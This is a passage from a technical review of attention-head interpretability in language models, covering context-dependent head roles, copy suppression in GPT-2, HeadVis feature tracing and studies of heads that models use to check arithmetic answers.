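A head that is used in two tasks may not do the same thing in both. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines heads whose output can be read as words describing the task. On average, 73% of the heads for a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples, and these shared heads produced the same outputs for both kinds of prompt. But when a head served two different tasks, it often produced distinct outputs for each.

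Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, examined such differences by changing only the question and keeping the facts and answer format the same. Their prompts state whether each of three arrows is present in a small diagram: A to B, B to C, and A to C. One task is to say whether the path from A through B to C is complete, and another is to say whether the direct arrow from A to C is present.

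They first slightly changed the output of one head and measured how later parts of the network responded. In all five models, the pattern of responses changed with the question. In a small Falcon model, for example, one head's influence on another more than doubled when the question asked about the direct arrow instead of the path.

Changing the question also changes the input, so in the next experiment the researchers left the written question alone. The prompt asked whether the arrow in Fact 1 was present. They took the average difference between the model's internal states for "Fact 2" and "Fact 1" questions and added it to the residual stream before layer 12, from the position of the fact number onward. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B then answered as if the question had been about Fact 2 on all 512 prompts where the two facts call for different answers. Both models kept the correct answer on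 all 512 prompts where the facts agree. Random edits of the same size changed no answers. The transfer again succeeded against an explicit instruction, though the researchers changed the whole residual stream at many positions instead of the output of a few heads.

Mohapatra and Bassett followed two heads through this edit. They measured how much each head's output changed when a single fact changed from absent to present. These are the figures for the later of the two heads in Gemma:

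| | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 16.42 | 0.21 |
| After the edit | 0.14 | 16.67 |

The head had responded almost only to Fact 1 and now responded almost only to Fact 2, about as strongly as before. The other head in Gemma and both heads in Qwen shifted in the same direction.

The effect of the earlier head on the later one changed too. The researchers estimated a linear map from changes in the earlier head's output to changes in the later head's, once with the edit and once without it, and used the maps to predict the later head's response to a new intervention. In Gemma, the map for the current task had 54% less error than the average of the two maps. In Qwen, it had only 5% less, and even the better map had just 19% less error than predicting no response. The evidence for a changed connection between the heads is therefore strong in Gemma and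 modest in Qwen.

Neither head controls the answer by itself. Restoring one head's original output while leaving the edit in place reversed only 0.6–1.6% of the shift in the answer. A researcher who ablated these heads one at a time might not have thought they were important enough to name.

### One operation with different inputs

These results pose a problem for task-role names, because a head named the "Fact 1 head" from the original prompts would be reading Fact 2 after the edit. They also pose a problem for mechanism names, because which fact the head responded to and what effect its output had both depended on the task. The head might therefore seem to have no fixed operation to name.

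A simpler reading is that the head performs one operation on two inputs. Write its output as

$$h = g(\text{request}, \text{facts})$$

where $g$ means "report whether the requested arrow is present". If every prompt requests Fact 1, the head looks like a detector for Fact 1. The edit changes the request, and the same $g$ now reports Fact 2. The nearly equal responses in the table, 16.42 and 16.67, are what this reading predicts.

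A head's influence on later parts of the model can change between prompts even if its own operation stays the same. A later head receives the earlier head's output along with everything else in the residual stream, and the softmax in its attention makes its response nonlinear. The same output from the earlier head can therefore shift the later head's attention a lot when two positions have similar scores, and hardly at all when one position's score is much higher than the rest. If this explains the change in influence, the earlier head's name can stay the same.

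A head's weights don't change between prompts, so every head computes one fixed function of its full input, even if it does several unrelated things. Saying that a head performs "one operation" is therefore informative only if a short description of that operation predicts what the head will do in cases other than those the description was based on.

Filter heads come closest to meeting that standard. Their proposed operation is to select the items in a list that fit a criterion, so they should work with criteria that the researchers didn't use to find them. Heads found with types of object transferred "find the actor" and similar requests 84% of the time. The rate was only 50% for nationalities and 4% for rhymes, so the description has to be limited to selecting by meaning. The heads also transferred almost nothing to prompts that put the question before the list, where the model mostly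 marks each matching item as it reads it and looks up the marks at the end. When Sen Sharma and colleagues removed the filter heads for a counting task, the model still counted correctly 90% of the time, although counting the fruit in a list would seem to require filtering.

Mohapatra and Bassett do not establish whether their heads use different features in each task or the same features with different effects. Their prompts could be used for a similar test of the "requested arrow" description. If the description is right, an edit that requests Fact 3 should make the same heads respond mainly to Fact 3, which neither original request was about. If the heads respond to something else, the description fits only the two requests it was based on.

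## Finding the operation in the weights and in ordinary text

The descriptions tested so far, such as "select the items that fit a criterion", began with prompts that researchers wrote for a particular task. A head may do most of its work on text that nobody thought to include. Researchers can find out by starting with the head instead of the task:

1. Run the model on a broad sample of text and collect the places where the head is most active, along with a random sample of its weaker responses.
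2. Work out separately what makes the head read from a position and what it then writes.
3. Express both in terms of features, because the token at a position may reveal little about what the residual stream holds there.
4. State a rule that could turn out to be wrong.
5. Test the rule on new inputs, including some where it predicts that the head will do nothing.

For the first step, it helps to know how a head usually attends. A head that attends from "was" to "October" in one sentence may do so in every sentence that contains both words. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average each head's attention between pairs of token types over a whole corpus, then measure how much the head's attention in a given context differs from that average. Ranking heads by this difference recovered many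 that earlier researchers had found with specific tasks, along with heads that track position or content. The ranking identifies heads that respond to context, but researchers still have to work out what those heads do.

### Explaining attention with features

A head's attention depends on a score for each pair of positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, divide that score into contributions from pairs of features. Leaving out scaling and the softmax, the score for reading from position $k$ at position $q$ is

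$$s_{qk} = x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k$$

A sparse autoencoder approximates each residual stream vector as a sum of feature directions, $x_q \approx \sum_i a_i f_i$ and $x_k \approx \sum_j b_j f_j$, where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the features' strengths at the two positions. Substituting these sums gives

$$s_{qk} \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \left(f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_j\right)$$

so each term is the contribution of one pair of features. A similar calculation with $W_O W_V$ shows which features the head writes when it reads from a position.

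Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built this calculation into a tool for browsing attention heads and used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. One head looked like an induction head, except that it was active on "gleam" in a poem that had not used the word before. It attended to the line break after "dream". In ordinary induction, a feature for the current token matches a feature for "the token after" an earlier copy of it. Here, a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was matching similar sounds instead of identical tokens. As in ordinary induction, it made the token it attended to, a line break, more likely. Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first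 items of two lists.

A list of feature pairs explains the score for one pair of positions. But the softmax makes attention depend on how that score compares with the scores at other positions, so a head may attend to a word mainly because nothing else scored higher, and the list doesn't show this. Kamath and colleagues also warn that they label heads by their role in the prompt they are studying, and don't expect the heads to have only that role elsewhere.

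Another approach starts from the weights alone. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object to naming heads one by one from chosen tasks, which they think produces an ever-growing dictionary of separate head types. They use a standard decomposition of a matrix into pairs of directions:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top$$

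The head attends strongly when the vector at the reading position lies along some $u_r$, the vector at the other position lies along the matching $v_r$, and $\sigma_r$ is large. Cho and colleagues treat these directions as features and label them automatically. This method doesn't require choosing a task, but the weights show only what a head could respond to. A pair of directions may have a large $\sigma_r$ but rarely occur together in real text, so the labels need to be checked against a sample of text.

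### From negative name movers to copy suppression

The best-documented case of a head whose task-role name was dropped comes from the sentences about two people at a store. *Interpretability in the Wild* measured each head's direct effect on the final logits by replacing its contribution with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. This sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name when done to heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, while it increased that preference when done to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which means those two heads normally reduce it.

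The researchers then tested what the heads write. They passed names through each head's output-value matrices, as if the head were attending only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was over 95% of the time for the first three heads, which are the name mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign reversed, heads 10.7 and 11.10 scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers called these two "negative name mover heads" and guessed that they help the model hedge against mistakes that would produce a high loss. The method tests copying and its opposite well, but the researchers applied it only to names.

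McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7, which they write as L10H7, on OpenWebText, a reproduction of GPT-2's training data. They propose a rule with three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends to that earlier appearance.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about the store, the head lowers the score of the right name only because the name movers have already copied that name as their prediction. The rule is not specific to names or to people giving each other things.

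McDougall and colleagues found evidence for the rule by sampling from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect. These completions accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sampled cases, all three steps were present: the same token was among the ten that earlier layers predicted most strongly, the two that the head attended to most, and the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

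The head's weights are consistent with its behavior on ordinary text. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96% of the vocabulary, a prediction of a token matches that token's own key better than any other token's. This result could have come from a head that matches identical tokens, since GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score predictions. But the match was much weaker when the team replaced the prediction with an ordinary input token.

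L10H7 also behaves as the rule predicts on repeated sequences of random tokens. It lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would promote, and does so more than any other head in the model. Earlier researchers had described this behavior separately as "anti-induction". Random sequences contain no grammar and no indirect objects, so this result is hard to explain if the head is dedicated to the original task.

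### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect. To get this figure, they removed everything the head does except what the rule allows. A head's output is a sum of contributions from the positions it reads, and they filtered it in two ways:

- For reading, they kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.
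- For writing, they kept only the part of each contribution that directly lowers the score of the token the head was reading.

They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with the originals, using KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If $\bar{D}_{\text{filtered}}$ is the average divergence with the filtered head and $\bar{D}_{\text{removed}}$ is the average after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its mean, then

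$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{filtered}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

The reading filter alone preserved 95.2% of the effect and the writing filter alone preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes. One likely reason is that the head often suppresses related words too. When the token the head read was among the ten most suppressed but not first, the top token was usually a variant of it, such as "prison" for "prisons". Function words such as "of" and "the" are exceptions to the rule, because the head suppresses them much less than other words.

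The choice of measure affects the figure considerably:

| What the researchers measured | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Change in next-token probabilities | 76.9% |
| Net change in the model's loss | 82% |
| Absolute change in the model's loss | 45% |
| Change in probabilities, with attention recalculated from the predicted token alone | 25% |
| The same, after adjustments such as including related words | 61% |

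In the net figure, cases where the head helps are offset by cases where it does harm, which are almost as common. The last two rows come from a stricter test of reading. The original reading filter removes most positions but leaves the head's real attention to the rest unchanged. In the stricter version, the researchers had to calculate that attention from the prediction, and most of the effect disappeared until they made the adjustments. They can predict where the head will attend much better than how strongly, and they acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when or how much it suppresses.

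L10H7's 76.9% was the highest score of any head in the last three layers, but the filters also preserved over 50% of the effect of many heads that nobody considers copy suppressors. The filters evidently remove less than their description suggests. Without the analysis of the weights and the examples from ordinary text, the 76.9% would be much less convincing evidence of copy suppression.

### When the new name spreads

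The name of a mechanism can also be applied too widely. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses "copy suppression" for a head in a small model that sorts lists. As in GPT-2, that head attends to the same tokens as a copying head and opposes it. But the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read what the copying head has predicted. Removing the copying components should therefore reduce what GPT-2's L10H7 writes, because nothing would then be predicting a repeated token, but it should not change what the suppressing head in the sorting model writes.

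The first of these effects occurs in GPT-2. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, the two suppressing heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the model's compensation for the loss. The backup name movers compensate in a different way.

McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may form to reduce overconfidence or to correct crude copying that the model learns early. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides some evidence for the second idea from Pythia models. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name only 32% of the time, usually favoring the name mentioned twice. A set of heads was already copying that name, while the head that later suppresses it gave the repeated mention less than 1% of its attention, so the copying evidently came first. In three sizes of model, transplanting the suppressing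 head's final weights into the early model produced 35–68% of the improvement that training eventually brought. But Dahiya and Blondin chose this head by its effect on one task, so it would need the same kind of study as L10H7 before anyone could say that it suppresses copying in general.

### The answer selection head

Kamath and colleagues had also studied how Haiku answers multiple-choice questions. In one prompt, the model must choose 1776, 1945 or 1865 as the year World War II ended. A "correct answer" feature is active at 1945. At the end of the prompt, certain heads match that feature with one for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, then copy the letter B. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses the name "answer selection head" for any head where this is "at least one mechanism", so a head with that name may also have other mechanisms.

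Luger and colleagues studied one of these heads on ordinary text and found that none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. This alone is weak evidence against the name, because such questions are very rare in ordinary text. But if the head were used only for them, they would still have been its strongest examples, because little else would have activated it.

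The attention patterns gave only a vague impression of what the head was doing, so the team traced the features involved in several examples, including a code function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case the head copied content from the position it read. It also made a similar match each time, pairing content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce content fitting that mark. In a multiple-choice question, the mark is "correct answer" and the matching position is the one just before the answer letter.

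However, different examples used entirely different features. The multiple-choice feature on the reading side never occurred with the sentiment feature on the other side. The head might therefore perform one operation, or many that share a pattern. To find out which, the team passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that the weights mapped close to it. The closest ones also marked relevant content. Those features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's weights bring them close together, so the head responds to them in much the same way. This is better evidence for a single operation than the resemblance between examples, because the weights could easily have kept the features apart.

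Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one thing, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they say they have no description precise enough to check against every example in a dataset. The rule can never fail if the only sign that content is "relevant" is that the head attends to it. To make the rule testable, one would first list the features that mark content as relevant, without looking at this head, and then use them to predict its attention on new text.

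Any such version would have to explain a result in the post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, which compares prompts that put the question before the options with prompts that put it after them. In these transformers, earlier positions can't use information from later ones, so when the options come first, the model can't mark one as correct while processing it. Yet in three combinations of Llama model and question type, nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer in both orders. Those heads might be copying a letter that different heads had selected in each order, and Haiku may work differently from Llama. But if Haiku's head also works when the question comes last, it must be matching something other than a mark placed on the correct option in advance.

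### The line width head

Some heads have no single operation to find. Earlier work at Anthropic had studied how Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. One early head attends from a line break to the previous line break, which helps the model compute the width of the line. Luger and colleagues found that the "line width head" does two other things on ordinary text:

- The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
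- The model splits many long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second piece to the first.

These three behaviors covered most of the examples the team saw. To check whether the behaviors are also distinct inside the head, the team used principal component analysis to plot the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. All three plots showed separate clusters for years, words and line breaks. The same plots for the answer selection head had shown one continuous cloud.

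The team treats such plots as a source of hypotheses, because activations can vary in ways that don't affect attention, and a real difference can lie in directions the plot omits. A stronger test would be to build three heads that each perform one of the behaviors and show that together they reproduce the original head. Nobody has yet done this for the line width head.

The head's weights don't fit the plausible idea that all three behaviors are one operation, returning to the start of the current unit, whether that is a line, a word or a number. The features that the weights linked most strongly to a year feature were all about years. If the head had a general way of recognizing units, features for words and lines should have been among them. The idea also predicts that the head should return to the start of a sentence or a quotation, but the team doesn't report this behavior.

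Even the rule for years was wrong in one respect. The attention patterns and the features both suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues put each of those years into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Nothing in the examples had indicated a limit, so they found it only by testing the whole range. They do not explain why it exists.

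### Same-set suppression

Luger and colleagues' last case is a head that attended mostly between places, people and teams. At first it seemed to link related items, but it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. The researchers tried sentences with one item that didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of to Modrić, who did.

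They then generated 185 sentences of the form "these five cities are all in this country", in which one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with about 20% expected if geography had no effect. The weights show how this happens. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the average is −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it is close to zero. The head therefore attends less to members of the same set, so the odd one out gets the most attention.

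The rule only partly held on ordinary text. Some strong examples had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. One apparent exception did fit the rule on closer study. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The team found a Zambian feature active at "a". An earlier head had written it there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity.

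To test this explanation, they replaced "Ivory Coast" with other countries:

| Country in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| The other 51 African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The rule correctly predicts Zambia's low result but doesn't explain why Ivory Coast gets three times as much attention as a typical foreign country, so something else about the name or the sentence must matter. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places but can't cleanly separate it from the rest.

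The 98% figure applies to sentences the team built around the rule. To find out how much of what the head does is covered by the rule, someone would have to draw random examples from ordinary text and count how many the rule predicts, as McDougall and colleagues did for copy suppression. Much of the material for such studies is now public. Lin and Chanin announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (2026) that the website Neuronpedia has HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

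### How general a description should be

It is always possible to make a description fit more cases by making it vaguer. "Moves information between positions" is true of every attention head and predicts nothing about any of them. A useful description also commits itself about where the head will have no effect. L10H7 shows the range of choices:

| Description of L10H7 | Prediction after "All's fair in love and" | Where it predicts no effect |
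|---|---|---|
| Lowers the right name in sentences about giving | No effect | All other text |
| Lowers names | No effect | Text without names |
| Lowers a predicted token that has already appeared | Lowers "love" | Wherever earlier layers predict only new tokens |
| Reduces overconfidence | Lowers whatever the model is too sure of | Wherever the model isn't overconfident |
| Moves information | None | Nowhere |

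The two narrow descriptions fail on this sentence. "Reduces overconfidence" is harder to dismiss, because removing the head's direct effect does make GPT-2 go from overconfident to underconfident, but the reduction is best understood as a result of copy suppression. Suppose the model is far too sure that the next word is "Paris", and "Paris" hasn't appeared in the text. Copy suppression predicts that the head will have no effect, because there is no earlier "Paris" to attend to, while "reduces overconfidence" predicts a large effect.

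The share of a head's effect that a rule explains can't show which level of generality is right, because a rule that permits everything explains 100%. Researchers should also report how much the rule excludes. McDougall and colleagues' reading filter is informative because it discards 95% of the earlier tokens and still preserves 95.2% of the effect.

"Fuzzy induction" needs the same care. Any two words are alike in some way, so "attends to what followed something similar" could fit almost any attention pattern. For the head that linked "gleam" to "dream", the description has to specify the sound. If the head matches whole rhymes, it should attend much less to the line break when "dream" is replaced with "sleep", which has the same vowel but doesn't rhyme. If it matches only vowels, that drop should occur with "night" but not with "sleep". Testing "sleep" would therefore help to decide how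 narrow the rule should be.

A rule can be at the right level and still be incomplete. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* uses half of a set of novels to select sixteen heads in Mistral 7B that read from an earlier occurrence of the current word, then tests those heads on the other half. The rule is to copy whatever followed the occurrence that the heads attend to, and this helps predict the model's next word. But most words have several earlier occurrences, and the rule doesn't specify which one the heads will attend to. Simple methods of choosing an occurrence from the text alone, such as taking the latest, improved the prediction only a little over half as much as using the heads did.

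A prediction that a head will have no effect also needs a threshold, because most heads are seldom completely inactive. In the same study, the median head put at least 90% of its attention on sinks, which hold no particular information for it to use, for only 3.8% of tokens. For a quarter of the heads, the figure was above 22.6%. A researcher who predicts no effect should decide beforehand how weak a response counts as no effect, for example by comparing it with the head's usual output on random text.

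## Worked case: do "verification" heads check answers?

Two studies from 2025 found attention heads that language models need when they judge whether arithmetic is right. One team called its heads "verification heads," and the other chose "consistency heads." In most of both teams' prompts, a right answer repeated a number from earlier in the text. On those prompts, a head that only matches numbers would have behaved just like one that checks answers.

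### Three heads in a model that solves number puzzles

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with three billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Training rewarded the model for reaching the target and for following a set format. By the end, the model wrote out every problem in the same way. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it tried one combination after another, marking each failure "(not 28)" and writing "(this works)" when it reached 40 × 14 / 20 = 28. This consistency let the researchers find exactly where the model marked each attempt as right or wrong.

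The target is in the prompt, so the model could check a result by comparing it with the target. To find heads that might do this, Lee and colleagues looked at points where the model had just written a correct result, and kept every head that gave at least 10% of its attention to the target. This left 33 of the model's 576 heads. They call these "previous-token heads", meaning heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, but the term usually means heads that attend to the token just before the current one. "Target-reading heads" would be a safer name, because the selection measured only attention to the target.

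On a correct attempt, the result and the target are the same number. The selection would include both a head that reads the target after every attempt and one that reads it only when the numbers match. Comparing the heads' attention after correct and incorrect attempts would show which kind they are.

The team narrowed the 33 heads to three in four steps:

1. They trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether it was about to write "this" or "not".
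2. In each layer, they picked the 50 neurons whose outputs pointed most nearly in the probe's direction for "this". Some of these neurons promote words such as "yes" and "correctly".
3. They scored each target-reading head by how strongly its output-value weights would activate those neurons.
4. They removed heads in order of their scores until the model stopped accepting correct solutions.

Removing three heads in one layer, L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14, was enough, and the team named these the verification heads. On 300 problems that the model had originally solved, removing either these three heads or all 33 made it reject its correct solutions almost every time and keep searching. The activity of most of the "this" neurons also fell to around zero or below.

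These results show that the model needs the three heads to accept a solution, but not what the heads contribute. Most attempts at a Countdown puzzle fail, so "not" is the usual verdict. If a head were removed, the model would still output "not", whether that head signals that two numbers match or only fetches the target so that later layers can compare them.

One of the team's printed transcripts suggests that the model bases its verdict on the result it has written, without recalculating. The model had to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. It tried 87 − 38 − 3, which does equal 46, but miscalculated the result as 113 and rejected it. A model that recalculated before giving its verdict would have accepted the combination. This is a single example, but researchers could collect many such errors from the same model and count how often the verdict follows the written number.

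Other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets, of up to 17 heads, that also disabled verification when turned off. L17H14 was in all of them, which makes it the best candidate for closer study. Lee and colleagues say they have found a critical component, not a complete circuit.

### The base model and a larger reasoning model

The team repeated the test on the base model, Qwen2.5 3B, which had not been trained on puzzles. They showed it five worked examples so it would use the same format. Removing the 33 heads again disabled verification almost completely, if one includes cases where the model rejected a correct solution and accepted it later. Removing only the three verification heads had a weaker effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that training on the puzzle strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

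If the heads perform a general operation, they should work before the model is trained on the puzzle. But the base model's original training text probably included plenty of checked arithmetic, so the result doesn't rule out heads that already specialized in checking.

The results were much less clear in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger, general reasoning model with no counterpart to the small model's three heads. To allow for longer prompts, the team lowered the attention threshold to 5%, which selected 552 of 1,920 heads. Scoring reduced these to 351, or 18% of the total. Removing them usually disabled verification only temporarily. The model would mark a correct solution "(not 62)" and then add, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." It evidently had another way to reach the verdict, perhaps by recalculating or by comparing the numbers again with other heads. With the original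 threshold of 10%, removing the selected heads disabled verification fully in 0.4% of cases and temporarily in 25%.

### The same wrong number written twice

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small models detect errors in solutions to simple word problems. A typical solution says that 5 + 8 = 13 and that Jane therefore has 13 apples. The researchers put a wrong number in either the equation or the final sentence and asked each model whether the solution was valid.

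They then tried a third version, in which the same wrong number appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples." They paired each solution containing an error with one that had none, and a model scored only if it judged both correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and calling every solution valid would score zero.

| Model | Wrong equation only | Wrong final number only | Same wrong number in both |
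|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

A model can spot a single wrong number without doing any arithmetic, because the two numbers disagree. When the same wrong number appears twice, the model has to work out 5 + 8. All four models can do this sum, and got it right every time they were asked to complete the equations. Yet Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which detected single errors almost perfectly, missed nearly all the repeated ones. The models were evidently relying on whether the numbers agreed.

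This control separates matching from correctness, which Lee and colleagues' main test does not do. It also shows why a high score on an error-detection test can be misleading, since anyone who saw only the results on single errors would have concluded that the mathematics model checks sums very well.

### What the consistency heads respond to

The researchers traced the models' verdicts to attention heads in the lower and middle layers, using a fast approximation of activation patching that estimates how much each connection between components matters. One of these heads, L12H2 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attends strongly from a digit of the final number to the corresponding digit of the equation's result if the two digits are the same. This model reads numbers one digit at a time, and every result in the study was between 10 and 19. When a solution had 13 in one place and 16 in the other, the head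 linked the two 1s but not the 3 and the 6. It linked both pairs of digits when the solution was correct, and also when 16 appeared in both places.

Bertolazzi and colleagues call heads with this pattern consistency heads. The name describes an operation more than a task, and it fits L12H2's behavior well, as long as "consistency" means that the digits agree, not that the reasoning is sound. The researchers also found heads with the opposite pattern, which attend to digits that differ.

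To test whether the heads control the verdict, the researchers copied the attention patterns of six of them in Qwen-2.5-1.5B from a solution with one wrong number into a solution with the same wrong number twice. The model then detected many more of the repeated errors. For comparison, the researchers also patched six randomly chosen heads.

The transfer succeeded, but it probably transferred a signal that the numbers disagree. The numbers in the patched solution agreed, so the model would have given the right verdict, "invalid", for the wrong reason. If so, the same patch should also make the model reject a correct solution. The procedure patched only solutions with a repeated error, so this prediction remains untested.

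Two details of the patch also weaken it as a measure of how much the heads normally matter. First, the researchers multiplied the copied attention by 3.1. A head's attention weights normally sum to one, so the patched heads wrote about three times as much into the residual stream as they ordinarily could. Second, the six random heads came from layers 1, 4, 9, 10, 11 and 27, while all six consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13. Patching any six heads in those two layers might have had a large effect.

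### Why the models don't use the sum they can compute

A probe could decode the correct sum from Qwen-2.5-1.5B's activations only in the higher layers, but the heads that compare digits are in the middle layers. The comparison therefore happens before the model has computed the sum. Phi-3 Mini also fits this explanation. It was the only model in which a probe could decode the sum fairly well in the middle layers, and it was by far the best at detecting repeated errors.

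The researchers then supplied the sum earlier. In "5 + 8 = 16", they took the residual stream at the digit 1 in layer 22, where the model should be predicting 3 as the next digit. They added it to the residual stream at the digit 6 in layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on single errors did not fall much. Three of the four models improved substantially with this kind of intervention.

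This is the most direct evidence that the small models contain the information needed to catch these errors but do not use it when they give a verdict. Another control would make the evidence stronger, because layer 22 may hold information besides the sum, such as a general sign that something is wrong. If the comparison uses the added sum, adding the state from a different problem, such as 5 + 9, should make the model reject a correct solution to 5 + 8.

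The evidence leaves some of the models' failures unexplained. Qwen-2.5-1.5B failed on about 40% of the pairs with a single error, where the numbers disagree and a digit-matching head should have detected the mismatch. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the circuits using only prompts that the models had judged correctly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) show why that can be a problem, using several published and automatically found circuits for the sentences about two people at a store. When they replaced everything outside each circuit with averages, the circuits reproduced 97–99% of GPT-2 small's right answers but only 11–42% of its wrong ones. A circuit for error detection could likewise explain why a model catches some errors but not why it misses others.

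### Larger models can check without matching

A few later studies cover larger models, including some that write out long reasoning before they answer. These studies help show whether number matching could be the full explanation, but they don't test whether a particular head is dedicated to checking.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied checking that involves no number to match. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then judged its own answers. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so its judgments were lenient but far from random. The probability it had assigned to a wrong answer when writing it did not predict whether it would later reject that answer. The model must therefore have used some other information.

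The researchers found some of that information at the line break just after the answer. Scrambling the representation of the answer almost abolished the model's ability to tell right from wrong. Restoring the normal activation at the line break alone, in layer 30, brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing this activation from an otherwise normal run did no harm, because the last token of the answer carried much the same information. The line break comes before the request to verify, and in a transformer later tokens can't influence the activation there, so the model had apparently evaluated its answer before it was asked to.

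These results show that a model can check an answer when the prompt contains nothing to compare it with. However, the researchers patched the whole residual stream rather than single heads, so Gemma may use different heads to judge trivia answers and to match digits, or some heads may contribute to both.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a repeated wrong number. The researchers inserted a mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning and let it continue. Three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters openly corrected the mistake in under 6% of grade-school word problems. In 55–78% of the problems, the reasoning ended with a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. In one case, the reasoning ended with $20, but the model answered $18. A model that only checked whether its numbers agreed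 would have answered $20.

So the larger models can recalculate, but they may be solving the problem again without checking their earlier conclusion. Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by hiding the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from, and the effect persisted. But reasoning usually restates the numbers in the question, so the model could still have solved the problem from those numbers.

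The recovery also largely disappears when the mistakes are the model's own. On the original word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of cases, and it still gave the right final answer in only about one in nine of those. This makes sense if the model recovers by solving the problem again, because it can usually solve the problems where the researchers inserted a mistake but can't reliably solve the ones it got wrong on its own.

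*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found a failure similar to those of the small models. It gave a reasoning model solutions with right answers, some reached by faulty reasoning. When the model judged a solution correctly, a probe told sound reasoning from faulty reasoning with about 89% accuracy. For faulty solutions the model accepted, the same probe did worse than chance, and training it on such cases barely helped. In these cases, the right answer seems to have kept the model from detecting the faulty steps internally as well as in its verdict. This is evidence that the model judges answers more than reasoning. It isn't evidence that the model matches digits, because the model may have worked out the right answer itself.

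Together, these findings make it unlikely that larger models check answers only by matching. They leave open whether the heads that match numbers in small models have counterparts in large ones, and whether any of those heads are used only for checking.

### Correctness that a probe can read

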